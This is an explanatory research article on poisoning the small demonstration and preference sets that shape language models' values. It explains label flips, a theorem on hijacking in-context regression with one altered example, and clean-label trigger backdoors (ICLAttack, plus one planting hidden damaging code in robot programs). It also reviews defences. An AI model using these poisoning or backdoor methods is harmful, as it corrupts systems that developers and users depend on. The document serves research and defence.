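# Poisoning the small example sets that specify a model's values

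## How a few examples specify a model's values, and how they can be poisoned

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples that a machine-learning system learns from, so that it learns something its developers never intended. Language models can be attacked this way with very few examples. Developers often specify how a model should behave, or which answers deserve reward, through a small set of examples, such as three demonstrations in a prompt, fifteen comparisons from one user, or a thousand examples for further training. (A demonstration is an example input paired with the response that the model should imitate.) Such a set specifies the model's values in the limited sense of the standards by which it answers people or grades other models. Small sets cost little to produce, and an expert can write every example with care. But each example then makes up a large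 share of the set, including any example that an adversary has poisoned.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, describe a training set-up that shows where a poisoned example could enter. They wanted a small model to write better short stories, a task with no answer key. They assumed that an expert can judge stories well but cannot read all the stories that training produces, so a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, did the routine grading. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert. In one version of the experiment, the grader's prompt contained five worked examples, each with the expert's detailed critique of a story and a score from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushed the writing model towards stories that this grader scored highly.

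Suppose an adversary wrote one of the five examples, with a high score and a critique praising a quality that the real expert would mark down. The adversary has no access to the writing model or the other four examples. If the grader learns the false standard, many of its later grades will partly reflect it, and training on those grades will shape the habits of a second model. Ye and Benton did not test this attack, and their results with honest examples give some reason to doubt that it would work in this form.

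### Three routes from examples to behaviour

The five graded stories work through in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The examples come before the new request, and the model continues the text in a way that fits them. Deleting a poisoned example from the prompt ends its direct effect, starting with the next request. In the story-writing case, some damage could remain because the writing model has already trained on the grades.

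Fine-tuning trains a model's weights further on a chosen dataset. When the dataset consists of demonstrations, each training step makes the demonstrated response to an input more probable. Anything the model learns from a poisoned demonstration stays in the weights after the demonstration is deleted. The surest way to remove what the model learned is to train again from a clean copy of the weights.

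People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A preference pair records such a judgment: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The standard way to learn from pairs goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

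P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model learns to score responses from pairs in which one response was chosen and the other rejected. If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. If one leads by 2, its probability is about 88%. Developers fit the model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, to find the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

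The derivative of that expression shows why a label flip, meaning poison that only swaps which response counts as better, can have a large effect. Each pair pulls on its own score gap with strength σ(−gap), where the gap is the current score of the "chosen" response minus that of the "rejected" one. If the reward model already scores the better response 2 points higher, a correct label pulls with a strength of about 0.12, while a flipped label pulls the other way with a strength of about 0.88. Labels that contradict the model's current scores move it most, so a false label on a clear case pulls strongly. In a large dataset, many correctly labeled pairs of the same kind pull back, but a set of fifteen may contain none.

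Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and penalizes it for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It assigns a response a higher reward the more training has raised that response's probability relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training on each pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A flipped label therefore affects the language model directly under DPO, while under RLHF it first distorts the reward model, which then scores responses that nobody labelled.

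### How small the sets are

Two papers argued that a small set of examples can be enough to align a model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, the first long stage of training on raw text, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) changed no weights. Their method, URIAL, places a system prompt (standing instructions) and the same three demonstrations before every request. With URIAL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 4.74 out of 5 when graded by OpenAI's models, compared with 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF.

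Lin and colleagues also compared a tuned model with its untuned original, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). At 77.7% of positions, the tuned model chose the token that the original ranked first. If examples mostly select among behaviours a model already has, it makes sense that a few are enough. A few bad examples could plausibly select a bad behaviour the same way, though neither paper tested this.

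These sets contain even fewer examples on any one subject. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 prompts were to some degree toxic or malicious, and each was paired with a response that partly or fully refused and explained why. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Altering one refusal would change 0.1% of the dataset but nearly 8% of its examples of how to handle harmful requests. One of URIAL's three demonstrations involves a morally sensitive request, but the evidence that it matters is mixed. Increasing the demonstrations from three to eight, including one more on safety, raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97. But the 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.88 with a single demonstration about renewable energy. Its safety in that test evidently came mostly from the system prompt and its earlier training, both of which a poisoned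 demonstration would have had to overcome.

By 2024, fine-tuning a model to one person's taste could be done with fewer than ten examples. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presented DITTO, which used seven demonstrations per author in its benchmarks and four per person in a study with 16 participants. The model writes its own attempts at each task, the method counts the human demonstration as better than all of them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. A human demonstration is the preferred response in 90% of the pairs in each training batch. If one of seven demonstrations were poisoned, it would be the preferred response in roughly 13% of all pairs, without the adversary having labelled any of them.

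Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, asked each person for 15 comparisons. Their method, PReF, first learns a few base reward functions (informal versus formal, concise versus elaborate) from many users' choices, then describes a new user by a weight on each. In a trial with 28 volunteers, the personalised answers won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default answers (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). PReF can also choose each new question to reduce the greatest remaining uncertainty about the user. In a separate test, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. False answers to these questions would presumably shift the weights as efficiently as honest ones, but they could only reweight qualities that the base functions already cover.

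| Set | Year | Size | How the examples act | Share of one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL, Lin and colleagues | 2023 | 3 demonstrations | In the prompt of an assistant | 33% |
| LIMA, Zhou and colleagues | 2023 | 1,000 demonstrations | Fine-tuning | 0.1% |
| DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues | 2024 | 7 demonstrations | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14% |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | 2025 | 15 preference pairs | Weights on learned reward functions | 6.7% |
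| Story grader, Ye and Benton | 2026 | 5 graded stories | In the prompt of a grader | 20% |

The last column shows what the poisoning rate (the share of examples in the set that are poisoned) would be if one example were poisoned. The poison count (the number of poisoned examples) would be one in every row.

### How much examples in a prompt count

An example can make up a large share of the set and still have little influence. Ye and Benton found their five-example prompts "largely ineffective". The writing model soon learned to get high scores from the grader in ways that the expert did not value, and it did so faster than when the grader used a written rubric. Fine-tuning the grader on thousands of expert gradings worked far better, recovering about 80% to 100% of the gap between the untrained writer's performance and the best that training on the expert's own scores could achieve. The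 adversary's example in the opening case might therefore have little effect, because the whole set of five has little effect.

Results differed for one variant, in which the grader's prompt held separate examples for each writing task. With as few as two examples per task, Qwen3-8B recovered about 35% of the gap. The same variant brought no improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was learning to write plans for alignment experiments. Where the variant worked, one poisoned example in two would be half of the expert guidance for its task. It would also have faced less scrutiny, because Ye and Benton did not run their selection step on the task-by-task prompts. For the shared prompts, they generated up to 20 candidates and kept the three whose grades best matched the expert's on 800 sample stories, which would tend to exclude a prompt with badly skewed grades.

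Research on personal reward models, which predict what one user would prefer, suggests that models may use the pairs in a prompt but pay little attention to the labels marking which response was preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models four past preference pairs per user, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels within those pairs without changing the text. They kept only the swaps that made the user's history imply the opposite answer, yet the prediction stayed the same in 85.95% of cases. The models did use the pairs, since including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one setting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the wording of old prompts and responses. Explicitly telling one model to attend to the labels helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on another.

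These were small models, with half a billion and one billion parameters. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in models with around three to four billion. With all of a user's training choices in the prompt (50 or 64 questions), the models picked the user's preferred answer out of four in 27% to 30% of test cases, where guessing gives 25%. On a second task, with three options, they scored 41% to 46%. Reward models trained on the same choices reached 63% to 72%. Thonet and colleagues attribute the weak results to the format, because language models have had little training in answering with an option's number. When the task was to write a response, a judge model preferred responses prompted with the user's choices to unpersonalised ones about 70% of the time. So examples may still affect what a model writes even when it predicts the user's choices poorly.

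Larger models seem to gain more from a few example judgments. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) put one to eight of an annotator's past judgments into the prompts of four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and asked them to predict that annotator's verdicts on new cases. The examples raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points. The gains were largest when the examples included the annotator's spoken reasons. Similarly, Ye and Benton found that a fine-tuned grader learned as much from the expert's critiques alone as from critiques and scores together.

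This evidence suggests that an attacker working through a prompt would achieve less by flipping a label than by rewriting a response or a stated reason. No study here tested that comparison with an adversary, but if labels have little influence in honest examples, they may have little in poisoned ones too. Their influence may grow, because researchers treat the neglect of labels as a fault to repair. Wang and colleagues' remedy turns each pair into a small temporary change to the model's weights. With this remedy, reversing the labels changed 78% of predictions instead of 14%. Each pair adds one term to a sum, and its label sets the sign of that term. They prove, for a single block of the network, that flipping every label exactly reverses the whole adjustment. By the same arithmetic, if four equally strong pairs point the same way, flipping one label leaves three minus one, or half the original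 adjustment.

### Who could alter an example, and why

An annotator controls labels, and sometimes the reasons given for them. One dishonest annotator may supply many of a set's pairs, so the number of poisoned examples may differ from the number of dishonest people. A contributor to a public source controls whole responses, and possibly the questions too. Strangers wrote 750 of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, which came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. An attacker could not have counted on getting a response into the set, because Zhou and colleagues took only top-voted Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, filtered them by length and style, and chose the Reddit items by hand.

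Users who give feedback also supply examples. DITTO's demonstrations can come from a person's edits to a model's output or from past interactions that the person liked. A user who gives a personal model false feedback mostly harms that model. The risk grows when a developer pools users' feedback, or when someone else gets into the account. Finally, a person who can edit a shared prompt library could change a model's behavior without training it. URIAL puts the same three demonstrations before every request, so one edit would reach every user at once.

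These people can change different parts of an example, and some changes are easier to notice than others. Flipping a label leaves the text unchanged, so a reviewer will notice it only by judging the pair again. Altering a response gives the attacker more options, but a reviewer could find the altered text. Changing the input lets the attacker choose the situations to which the example's lesson applies.

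The attacker's knowledge matters as much. The weakest attacker writes one example without knowing the rest of the set or the base model. A stronger one has seen the other examples, knows which base model the developer will use, and can test the attack on a copy of it, which is easy when the model is public. Defenders should treat results from experiments that give the attacker full knowledge as a worst case.

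Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want a general shift, such as a grader that favours a certain kind of answer everywhere. Others want a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing will reveal a general shift if it is big enough to matter, but a backdoored model can pass the same tests because ordinary test cases do not contain the trigger. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, this rate is measured on cases that contain the trigger. The effort an attack requires is measured by how many examples the attacker must control, and how far they must alter each one, to reach a given goal.

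### Poison and honest disagreement

Preference data contain many labels that someone would consider wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had people compare responses, any two judges agreed about 80% of the time, counting cases where only one called a tie as half an agreement. On a more subjective task, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time. When Ye and Benton's expert model graded the same story repeatedly, its scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If an adversary inflated one score by 5 points, the change would be within the grader's normal variation.

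Honest noise and poison differ in intent and, usually, in how the errors are arranged. If 20 labels in 100 are wrong and the errors are scattered at random over many subjects, they slightly weaken what the model learns about each. If an adversary places the same 20 errors on one subject, they can reverse what the model learns about it and leave the rest intact, without changing the overall error rate. Honest disagreement can also be systematic, and an annotator who diverges from the consensus in this way can look much like an attacker in the data. He and colleagues started from the view that annotators often disagree because they apply different standards, and they found that people who diverged from the consensus were harder for a model to imitate.

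Very small sets make the problem worse because they contain too few labels for statistics to be much help. If one honest label in five disagrees with the majority view, a set of 15 pairs will contain three such labels on average, and often one or two more or fewer. A single flipped label would raise the expected number from three to just under four, which is well within that ordinary variation.

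## One altered example in a model that learns linear regression from its prompt

How far one altered example can move a model's answer depends on how the model combines its examples. Researchers can write down exactly how a small model that learns linear regression from its prompt does this, though nobody can for a large language model. They have proved that someone who alters one example can choose the small model's answer, however many unaltered examples the prompt contains.

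Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) only on linear regression problems. Each problem has its own hidden list of weights w, and every unaltered label y is exactly the weighted sum w · x of its input x. The prompt contains M labeled examples, followed by a query, an input without a label. The model has to infer the hidden weights from these examples, which is called in-context learning.

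### The theorem

The proof concerns a transformer with one layer of linear attention. Attention lets a transformer use information from other positions in its input, and the linear version omits the softmax, which converts attention strengths into shares that add up to one. Earlier work had shown that such a model, once trained on regression problems, in effect starts with weights of zero, adjusts them slightly with one step of gradient descent to reduce the error on the examples in its prompt, and applies the updated weights to the query.

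The attacker replaces one example to make the model output a particular number, which Anwar and colleagues call hijacking. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that replacing any single example in any prompt can force any target number. The attacker can either keep an ordinary, randomly drawn input and choose the label, or fix any nonzero label and choose the input. Both methods work with probability one over the random draws and at every stage of the model's training, so more training on clean prompts does not remove the weakness. The attacker does need to know the model's weights, the other examples and the query, because the formulas for the altered example contain all three.

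### Why one example is enough

For this model the prediction has a simple form, where q is the query and W is a matrix fixed by training:

prediction = (1/M) × [y₁(x₁ · Wq) + y₂(x₂ · Wq) + … + y_M(x_M · Wq)]

The model multiplies each example's label by a measure of how closely the example's input matches the query, then averages these contributions. The formula neither limits the size of a contribution nor discards outliers. An attacker can therefore add up the other M − 1 contributions, calculate what the last one must be for the average to equal the target, and choose a label or an input that produces it.

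The simplest case has one feature and W equal to 1. Every input is 1 and every unaltered label is 2, so the model predicts 2. An attacker wants it to predict −2. With ten examples, nine of them unaltered, the altered label y must satisfy (9 × 2 + y)/10 = −2, which gives y = −38. With 100 examples, y must be −398, so the attacker still controls only one example but has to alter it roughly ten times as much.

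A label of −38 among nine labels of 2 would be easy to spot, and a model that took the median of the labels would ignore it. The second half of the theorem shows that the attacker can instead keep the original label of 2 and change the input from 1 to −19, because 2 × (−19) is also −38. Someone who checked only the labels would find nothing unusual.

An attacker who controls the input can do more than the theorem states. The formula depends on the examples only through the average of y times x, and one freely chosen pair can set that average to any list of numbers. The fully trained model would then answer every query as if the hidden weights were whatever the attacker chose, even if the attacker didn't know the queries in advance. This is more worrying than the attack in the theorem when the attacker wants to shift a model's standards generally.

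Limiting the range of the examples limits how far one altered example can move the prediction. Suppose that inputs stay at 1 and every label must lie between −2 and 2. An attacker does the most damage with one example by changing its label from 2 to −2, which lowers the average by 4/M. With k labels altered this way, the prediction is 2 − 4k/M, so the attacker must alter at least half the labels to bring it to zero or below, and all of them to reach −2.

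| Examples in the prompt | Single label that forces −2, with no limit | Lowest prediction from one altered label within the limits | Altered labels needed to reach 0 within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −38 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 100 | −398 | 1.96 | 50 |

The same fraction, one half, appears in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), where labels are +1 or −1 and some examples carry a corrupting pattern with an arbitrary label. The paper's guarantee of correct answers from a one-layer linear transformer holds only if fewer than half the examples are corrupted, and the number of examples it requires grows without limit as the share approaches half. In simulations, the transformer's errors became large once the share passed half. A one-layer Mamba, which has a gate that can reduce the influence of individual examples, kept its error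 below 1% with close to 80% corrupted. But 60% of the examples in its training prompts had been corrupted, with patterns related to those in the test, so the gate had already learned to discount similar examples.

A preference label is limited in the same way, so the one-example theorem does not apply to a label flip on its own.

### Tests on larger transformers

Anwar and colleagues also attacked transformers built like GPT-2, with ordinary softmax attention and, in most tests, eight layers. These models had about 6.4 million parameters and were trained only on regression problems, not language. Each problem had 20 features and 40 examples. No formula gives the right alteration for such a model, so the researchers searched for one by adjusting the chosen examples over 100 steps to bring the prediction closer to the target.

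Altering one input was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Altering only labels generally took several examples, whereas one was enough in the linear model. Part of the reason may be that a random input in 20 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the query, so changing its label has little effect on the prediction, while an attacker who chooses the input can align it with the query. In the linear model, an attacker can compensate for a poorly aligned input with a very large label, but the larger models may not respond to such a label in proportion. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for regression, behaved similarly under the same kind of search.

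Longer prompts made the models more robust to a fixed number of altered examples, but made almost no difference when the altered examples were a fixed proportion of the prompt. In this setting, then, adding honest examples means an attacker must alter more examples to have the same effect, though the comparison used a separate model for each prompt length, trained on prompts of that length. Adding layers did not consistently improve robustness.

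Attacks transferred quite well between small transformers of three or six layers, even when the two models had started training from different random weights. They transferred poorly between larger models, although these had the same design and training and were about equally accurate. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger models had learned different methods for the same task, but their tests do not identify the methods. Altered examples calculated from the theorem's formulas made the GPT-2-style models' predictions much less accurate but did not move them to the target. So an attacker could spoil a model's answers with examples designed for a different model, but seems to need examples designed for the right model to get a specific answer, at least at these sizes.

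### Training against altered examples

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered by an attack, so that it learns to answer correctly anyway. Anwar and colleagues altered one or three examples per prompt, generating new attacks against the model as it learned. Doing this for the last 100,000 steps, after ordinary training, worked about as well as doing it throughout.

Models trained against three altered examples also resisted seven much better than before, especially when the training had altered inputs. Training on altered labels gave only modest protection against altered inputs, and vice versa. Accuracy on unaltered prompts fell very slightly after training on altered inputs and moderately after training on altered labels. Anwar and colleagues call the success of this training surprising, because statisticians have found it hard to design regression methods that withstand an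 adaptive adversary, but they also warn that the task is simple.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, offer a theory of why training on few altered examples might protect against more. They objected that the one-example proof lets the attacker write any number, so they limited how far each altered input could be from an honest one. For a linear transformer trained on such inputs, their upper bound on the error depends on √(M_test)/M_train, where M_test is the number of altered examples in the attack and M_train the number in training. Ignoring constants, training against 6 altered examples would keep the bound at the same level for attacks with up to 36. Because the constants are unspecified, the result describes how protection grows but not its size. Fu and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in language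 models with one family of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), though those attacks append tokens to a request rather than poison demonstrations.

Adversarial training has also worked when the corrupted part of the prompt is a reward. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), a GPT-2-style model chose actions from a record of its past actions and their rewards, while a population of adversaries learned to falsify some of those rewards within a soft budget. On bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, the trained model outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards.

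Adversarial training may have drawbacks. For one family of classification problems, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean inputs even with unlimited data, and that robust prediction requires more demonstrations. Kumano's adversary alters only the query, so the paper doesn't establish either drawback for poisoned demonstrations.

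### Hostile examples that are true

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion from a different theory in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. Their attacker can use only factually correct examples. The model has to decide on which side of a boundary the query falls. The attacker picks an input much like the query but just across the boundary, so its correct label is the opposite of the query's, and fills the prompt with N copies of this labeled example.

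The prompt contains no friendly examples to offset the hostile ones, but the model's training does offset them. The boundaries in its training problems cluster around a typical direction, and the trained model starts from that direction instead of from zero, so it would probably classify the query correctly with no examples at all. Each of its L layers then acts as one step of gradient descent on the prompt. The best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in a training prompt, so each example has only a small effect on a model trained on long prompts.

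A few hostile examples then rarely flip the answer. If N is below about n/d^(3/2), where d is the number of features, the error rate stays almost the same as with an empty prompt. With 20 features and training prompts of 400 examples, that covers about four hostile examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For larger attacks, the theory gives an upper bound on the error:

error ≤ c₁ − c₂(1 − a/L)^L, with a proportional to Nd/n

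The bound gets worse with more hostile examples and better with longer training prompts and more layers. The benefit of adding layers is limited, though. If a is 0.5, the term (1 − a/L)^L is 0.5 for one layer and 0.597 for eight, and it can never exceed 0.607. In simulations, accuracy fell towards 50% as hostile examples were added, but deeper models stayed more accurate. Deeper versions of the original GPT-2 language models were also harder to mislead. The 12-layer version named basketball as Rafael Nadal's best sport after reading twice that Nadal is not good at basketball. The 24-layer version did so after eight repetitions and the 36-layer version after eleven. These models also differ in width, so the difference may not be due to depth alone.

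This theory is compatible with Theorem 4.1. In both, the examples' contributions add up. In the classification theory, the attacker can make each contribution only so large and the model's memory counteracts it, whereas the linear regression model has no such memory and accepts contributions of any size. This difference may also explain why Anwar and colleagues saw no gain from depth. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, also find that capacity helps. In their bound for linear transformers, the disturbance that a model can tolerate grows with the square root of the width of its attention heads, and tests on 21 pretrained language models of up to 7 billion parameters are qualitatively consistent with this. But their disturbance shifts the whole distribution of tasks, so their results provide little evidence about a single example carefully chosen by an adversary.

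### From regression to language models

An attacker who writes text cannot insert a label of −398, because words come from a finite vocabulary. But a written response has no agreed maximum strength, so one demonstration among ten may have more than a tenth of the total influence.

Language models do more than average their examples. In the linear regression model, flipping the sign of every label exactly reverses the prediction. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the equivalent test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across eight classification tasks. The model's average accuracy was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples, and 52.8% with eight whose labels were systematically flipped. The drop with flipped labels is serious, but a model that had adopted the reversed rule would have scored much lower on tasks with two labels. The ordinary meanings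 of the labels limited the effect of the flipped examples, much as memory does in the classification theory. The personal reward models that mostly ignored swapped labels in Wang and colleagues' tests showed the same resistance more strongly.

In other conditions the examples override the meanings of the labels. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes six models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell to 12% or less when every demonstration carried the same label. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and almost none on the correct answer. They seemed to be choosing from the labels in the prompt. If so, which labels appear in a small set could matter more than any average over it. In a prompt with two demonstrations that comply and one that refuses, changing the refusal to compliance would leave no example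 of refusal. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested an adversary who changes just one label.

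## Backdoors planted in prompt demonstrations

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor in a prompt without giving any demonstration a wrong label. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, ICLAttack. In the paper's main test, a language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative after reading about a dozen labelled examples. The attacker adds the same irrelevant sentence to the end of four to six of the negative reviews. These reviews are negative, so checking the labels would reveal no mistakes. But the added sentence appears only in reviews labelled negative, and when a glowing new review ends with the same sentence, the model usually labels that review negative.

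### Results on the original models

Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on 15 open models with 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters. Five models from Meta's OPT family misclassified an average of 94.3% of positive reviews containing the trigger sentence as negative. On reviews without it, their accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 91.3% before the poisoning, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The largest model, Falcon-180B, gave the attacker's answer 86.6% of the time. On a second task, the same five OPT models labeled every offensive post containing the trigger as inoffensive.

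The demonstrations caused the effect. When the trigger sentence appeared in the new reviews but not in the demonstrations, three of the OPT models gave the attacker's answer in only 1.0% to 2.6% of cases. The trigger's position also mattered. With the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger came at the end of each review, 36.2% when it came at the start and 19.8% when its position varied at random. The end of a review is next to its label, so the model may have been continuing a local pattern more than learning a general rule about the trigger.

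The attack's success rate stayed above 90% only when the attacker poisoned more than four demonstrations, which is over a third of the prompt. In the linear regression model, one altered example was enough, but there the attacker could make its contribution as large as necessary.

The attacker also needs a lot of access. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls how the prompt is built and that users can only submit queries, as with a spam filter from a dishonest supplier. The query must also contain the trigger, which is easy to arrange if the attacker sends the spam too. Someone with this much control could instead add an instruction to misjudge certain inputs. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, it succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-J-6B, compared with 98% for ICLAttack. On a smaller model, it succeeded only 42% of the time, compared with 97% for ICLAttack. The main advantage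 of poisoned demonstrations is probably that they are harder to notice, since a dozen correctly labelled reviews look less suspicious than a malicious instruction.

### Why correctly labelled poison can work

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, explain the attack with Bayes' rule. They suppose that the model weighs two rules that could have produced the demonstrations. The task rule is to judge the review's sentiment, and the attack rule is to answer "negative" whenever the trigger is present. With m poisoned and n clean demonstrations,

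odds of the task rule over the attack rule = prior odds × a^m × b^n

Here a is the probability of a poisoned demonstration's label under the task rule divided by its probability under the attack rule, and b is the same ratio for a clean demonstration. The attack succeeds with probability at most 1/(1 + odds).

Suppose the task rule gives a poisoned review its correct label with probability 0.8, because the model is a little unsure of the sentiment, while the attack rule gives it that label with certainty. Each poisoned review then multiplies the odds of the task rule against the attack rule by 0.8, and five of them cut the odds to about a third of their original value. If the attacker instead put the trigger in a positive review and labelled it negative, the task rule would give that label a probability of only 0.2. Correctly labelled examples are harder to notice, but it would take about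 seven of them to shift the odds as much as one mislabelled example.

If the model were certain of every review's sentiment, a would equal 1 and correctly labelled poison would have no effect. This might be one reason stronger models resist the attack better. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because the bound assumes that the probabilities of the two rules vary independently. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a model that has only two rules to choose between.

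### Retests on newer models

Ren and colleagues also repeated ICLAttack on film reviews, using some of the original models and several newer ones.

| Model | Success in the 2024 test | Success in the 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.9% | 33.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | not tested | 93.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | not tested | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 6.9% |
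| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.2% |

The large drops on two of the original models suggest that success depends on details of the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that the attack is sensitive to which demonstrations are chosen. Llama 3 was much harder to attack than a Llama 2 model of similar size, so training seems to matter as well as size. Some of GPT-4o's 7.2% may be ordinary mistakes, since it also misclassified 1.6% of clean reviews. Nobody appears to have published a test of ICLAttack on the leading models of 2026, so the success rates above 90% come from models that developers have largely replaced.

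Zhao and colleagues reported 92.7% success on GPT-4 in a test where the model wrote summaries. But they also changed the demonstrated answers and added biased instructions, so it was not a clean-label attack.

### Altering text, altering labels and choosing examples

Studies of hostile prompts often mix up three kinds of attack: altering a demonstration's text, altering its label, and choosing which demonstrations appear.

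Work on altering the text of demonstrations goes back to *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its attack, advICL, misspells or replaces a few words in the demonstrations without changing the labels or the query. It uses no trigger, and any wrong answer counts as a success. When LLaMA-7B sorted encyclopedia articles by subject, the attack's success rate rose from 59% with one demonstration to 98% with eight. The attacker could alter every demonstration, so a longer prompt also offered more text to change. The result is therefore weak evidence that longer prompts are less safe when only one of eight demonstrations is altered.

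The basic version of advICL tailors its changes to a single query, using the model's output probabilities. Wang and colleagues also tuned one set of changes on 15 queries and tested it on others. With eight demonstrations, accuracy on unseen articles fell from 79% to 22%. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 64% to 58%.

Correctly labelled demonstrations can also make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to change their sentiment, often by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. They replaced between a quarter and all of the 32 demonstrations with these edited reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across model families, sometimes below its level with no demonstrations. The models included recent ones from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Across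 the tasks, the harm was greatest for smaller models and larger shares of edited examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negations leads the model to expect reversals where there are none. An attacker could use this to reduce a model's accuracy, but the experiments do not show how to make it give a particular answer.

An attacker who can only select from a pool of honest examples can still control the mix of labels. *In-Context Fixation* reports a collapse when every label is the same, and accuracy also fell with a less extreme mix. Qwen3-8B was right 86% of the time when its eight demonstrations had balanced labels, but only 42% of the time when seven of the eight had the opposite label to the correct answer. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would not notice the imbalance, because the problem is which examples were left out.

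### From wrong labels to harmful conduct

Most of these experiments measured only which label a model chose. A moderation system that passes offensive posts would do real damage, but passing them does not show that the model's standard of offensiveness changed. The model may have learned only which word to output after the trigger.

Ren and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior by having four older GPT-style models write free responses. When the attacker wanted a negative tone, 6% to 36% of responses had one if the input contained the trigger, compared with 1% to 12% if it didn't. When the attacker wanted refusals, the models refused 30% to 90% of requests with the trigger, but also 10% to 72% of those without it. The model that refused most often refused 90% of requests with the trigger and 72% without it, so the poison had mostly made it refuse in general.

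*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured what robots did. In the main tests, GPT-3.5 reads eight demonstrations, then writes short programs that control a robot or process images. Four of the demonstrations pair a request containing an ordinary word with a program that calls an extra function. The function has a harmless name but contains hidden damaging code that runs when a particular object appears in the camera's view. The attacker must therefore supply the demonstrations, install the function in the robot's software and place the object.

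The attack succeeded in 82.5% of household tasks, 83.3% of object-handling tasks and 86.6% to 92.5% of cases on four image tasks. These figures depended on demonstrations optimized over 20 rounds, in which one language model evaluated how well the examples worked and others reworded them without changing the demonstrated programs. On a task about pairs of images, the optimized examples succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for eight examples drawn at random from the same pool. The poisoning rate was about half in both cases, so most of the difference came from the wording.

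That gap may exaggerate the value of optimization. Liu and colleagues also adapted ICLAttack to the same image task, and it reached 67.2% without their optimization. But when requests didn't contain the trigger word, it still inserted the harmful function into 56% of programs, compared with 9.5% for the optimized examples. Optimization seems to have helped at least as much with preventing the backdoor from activating without the trigger as with making it work.

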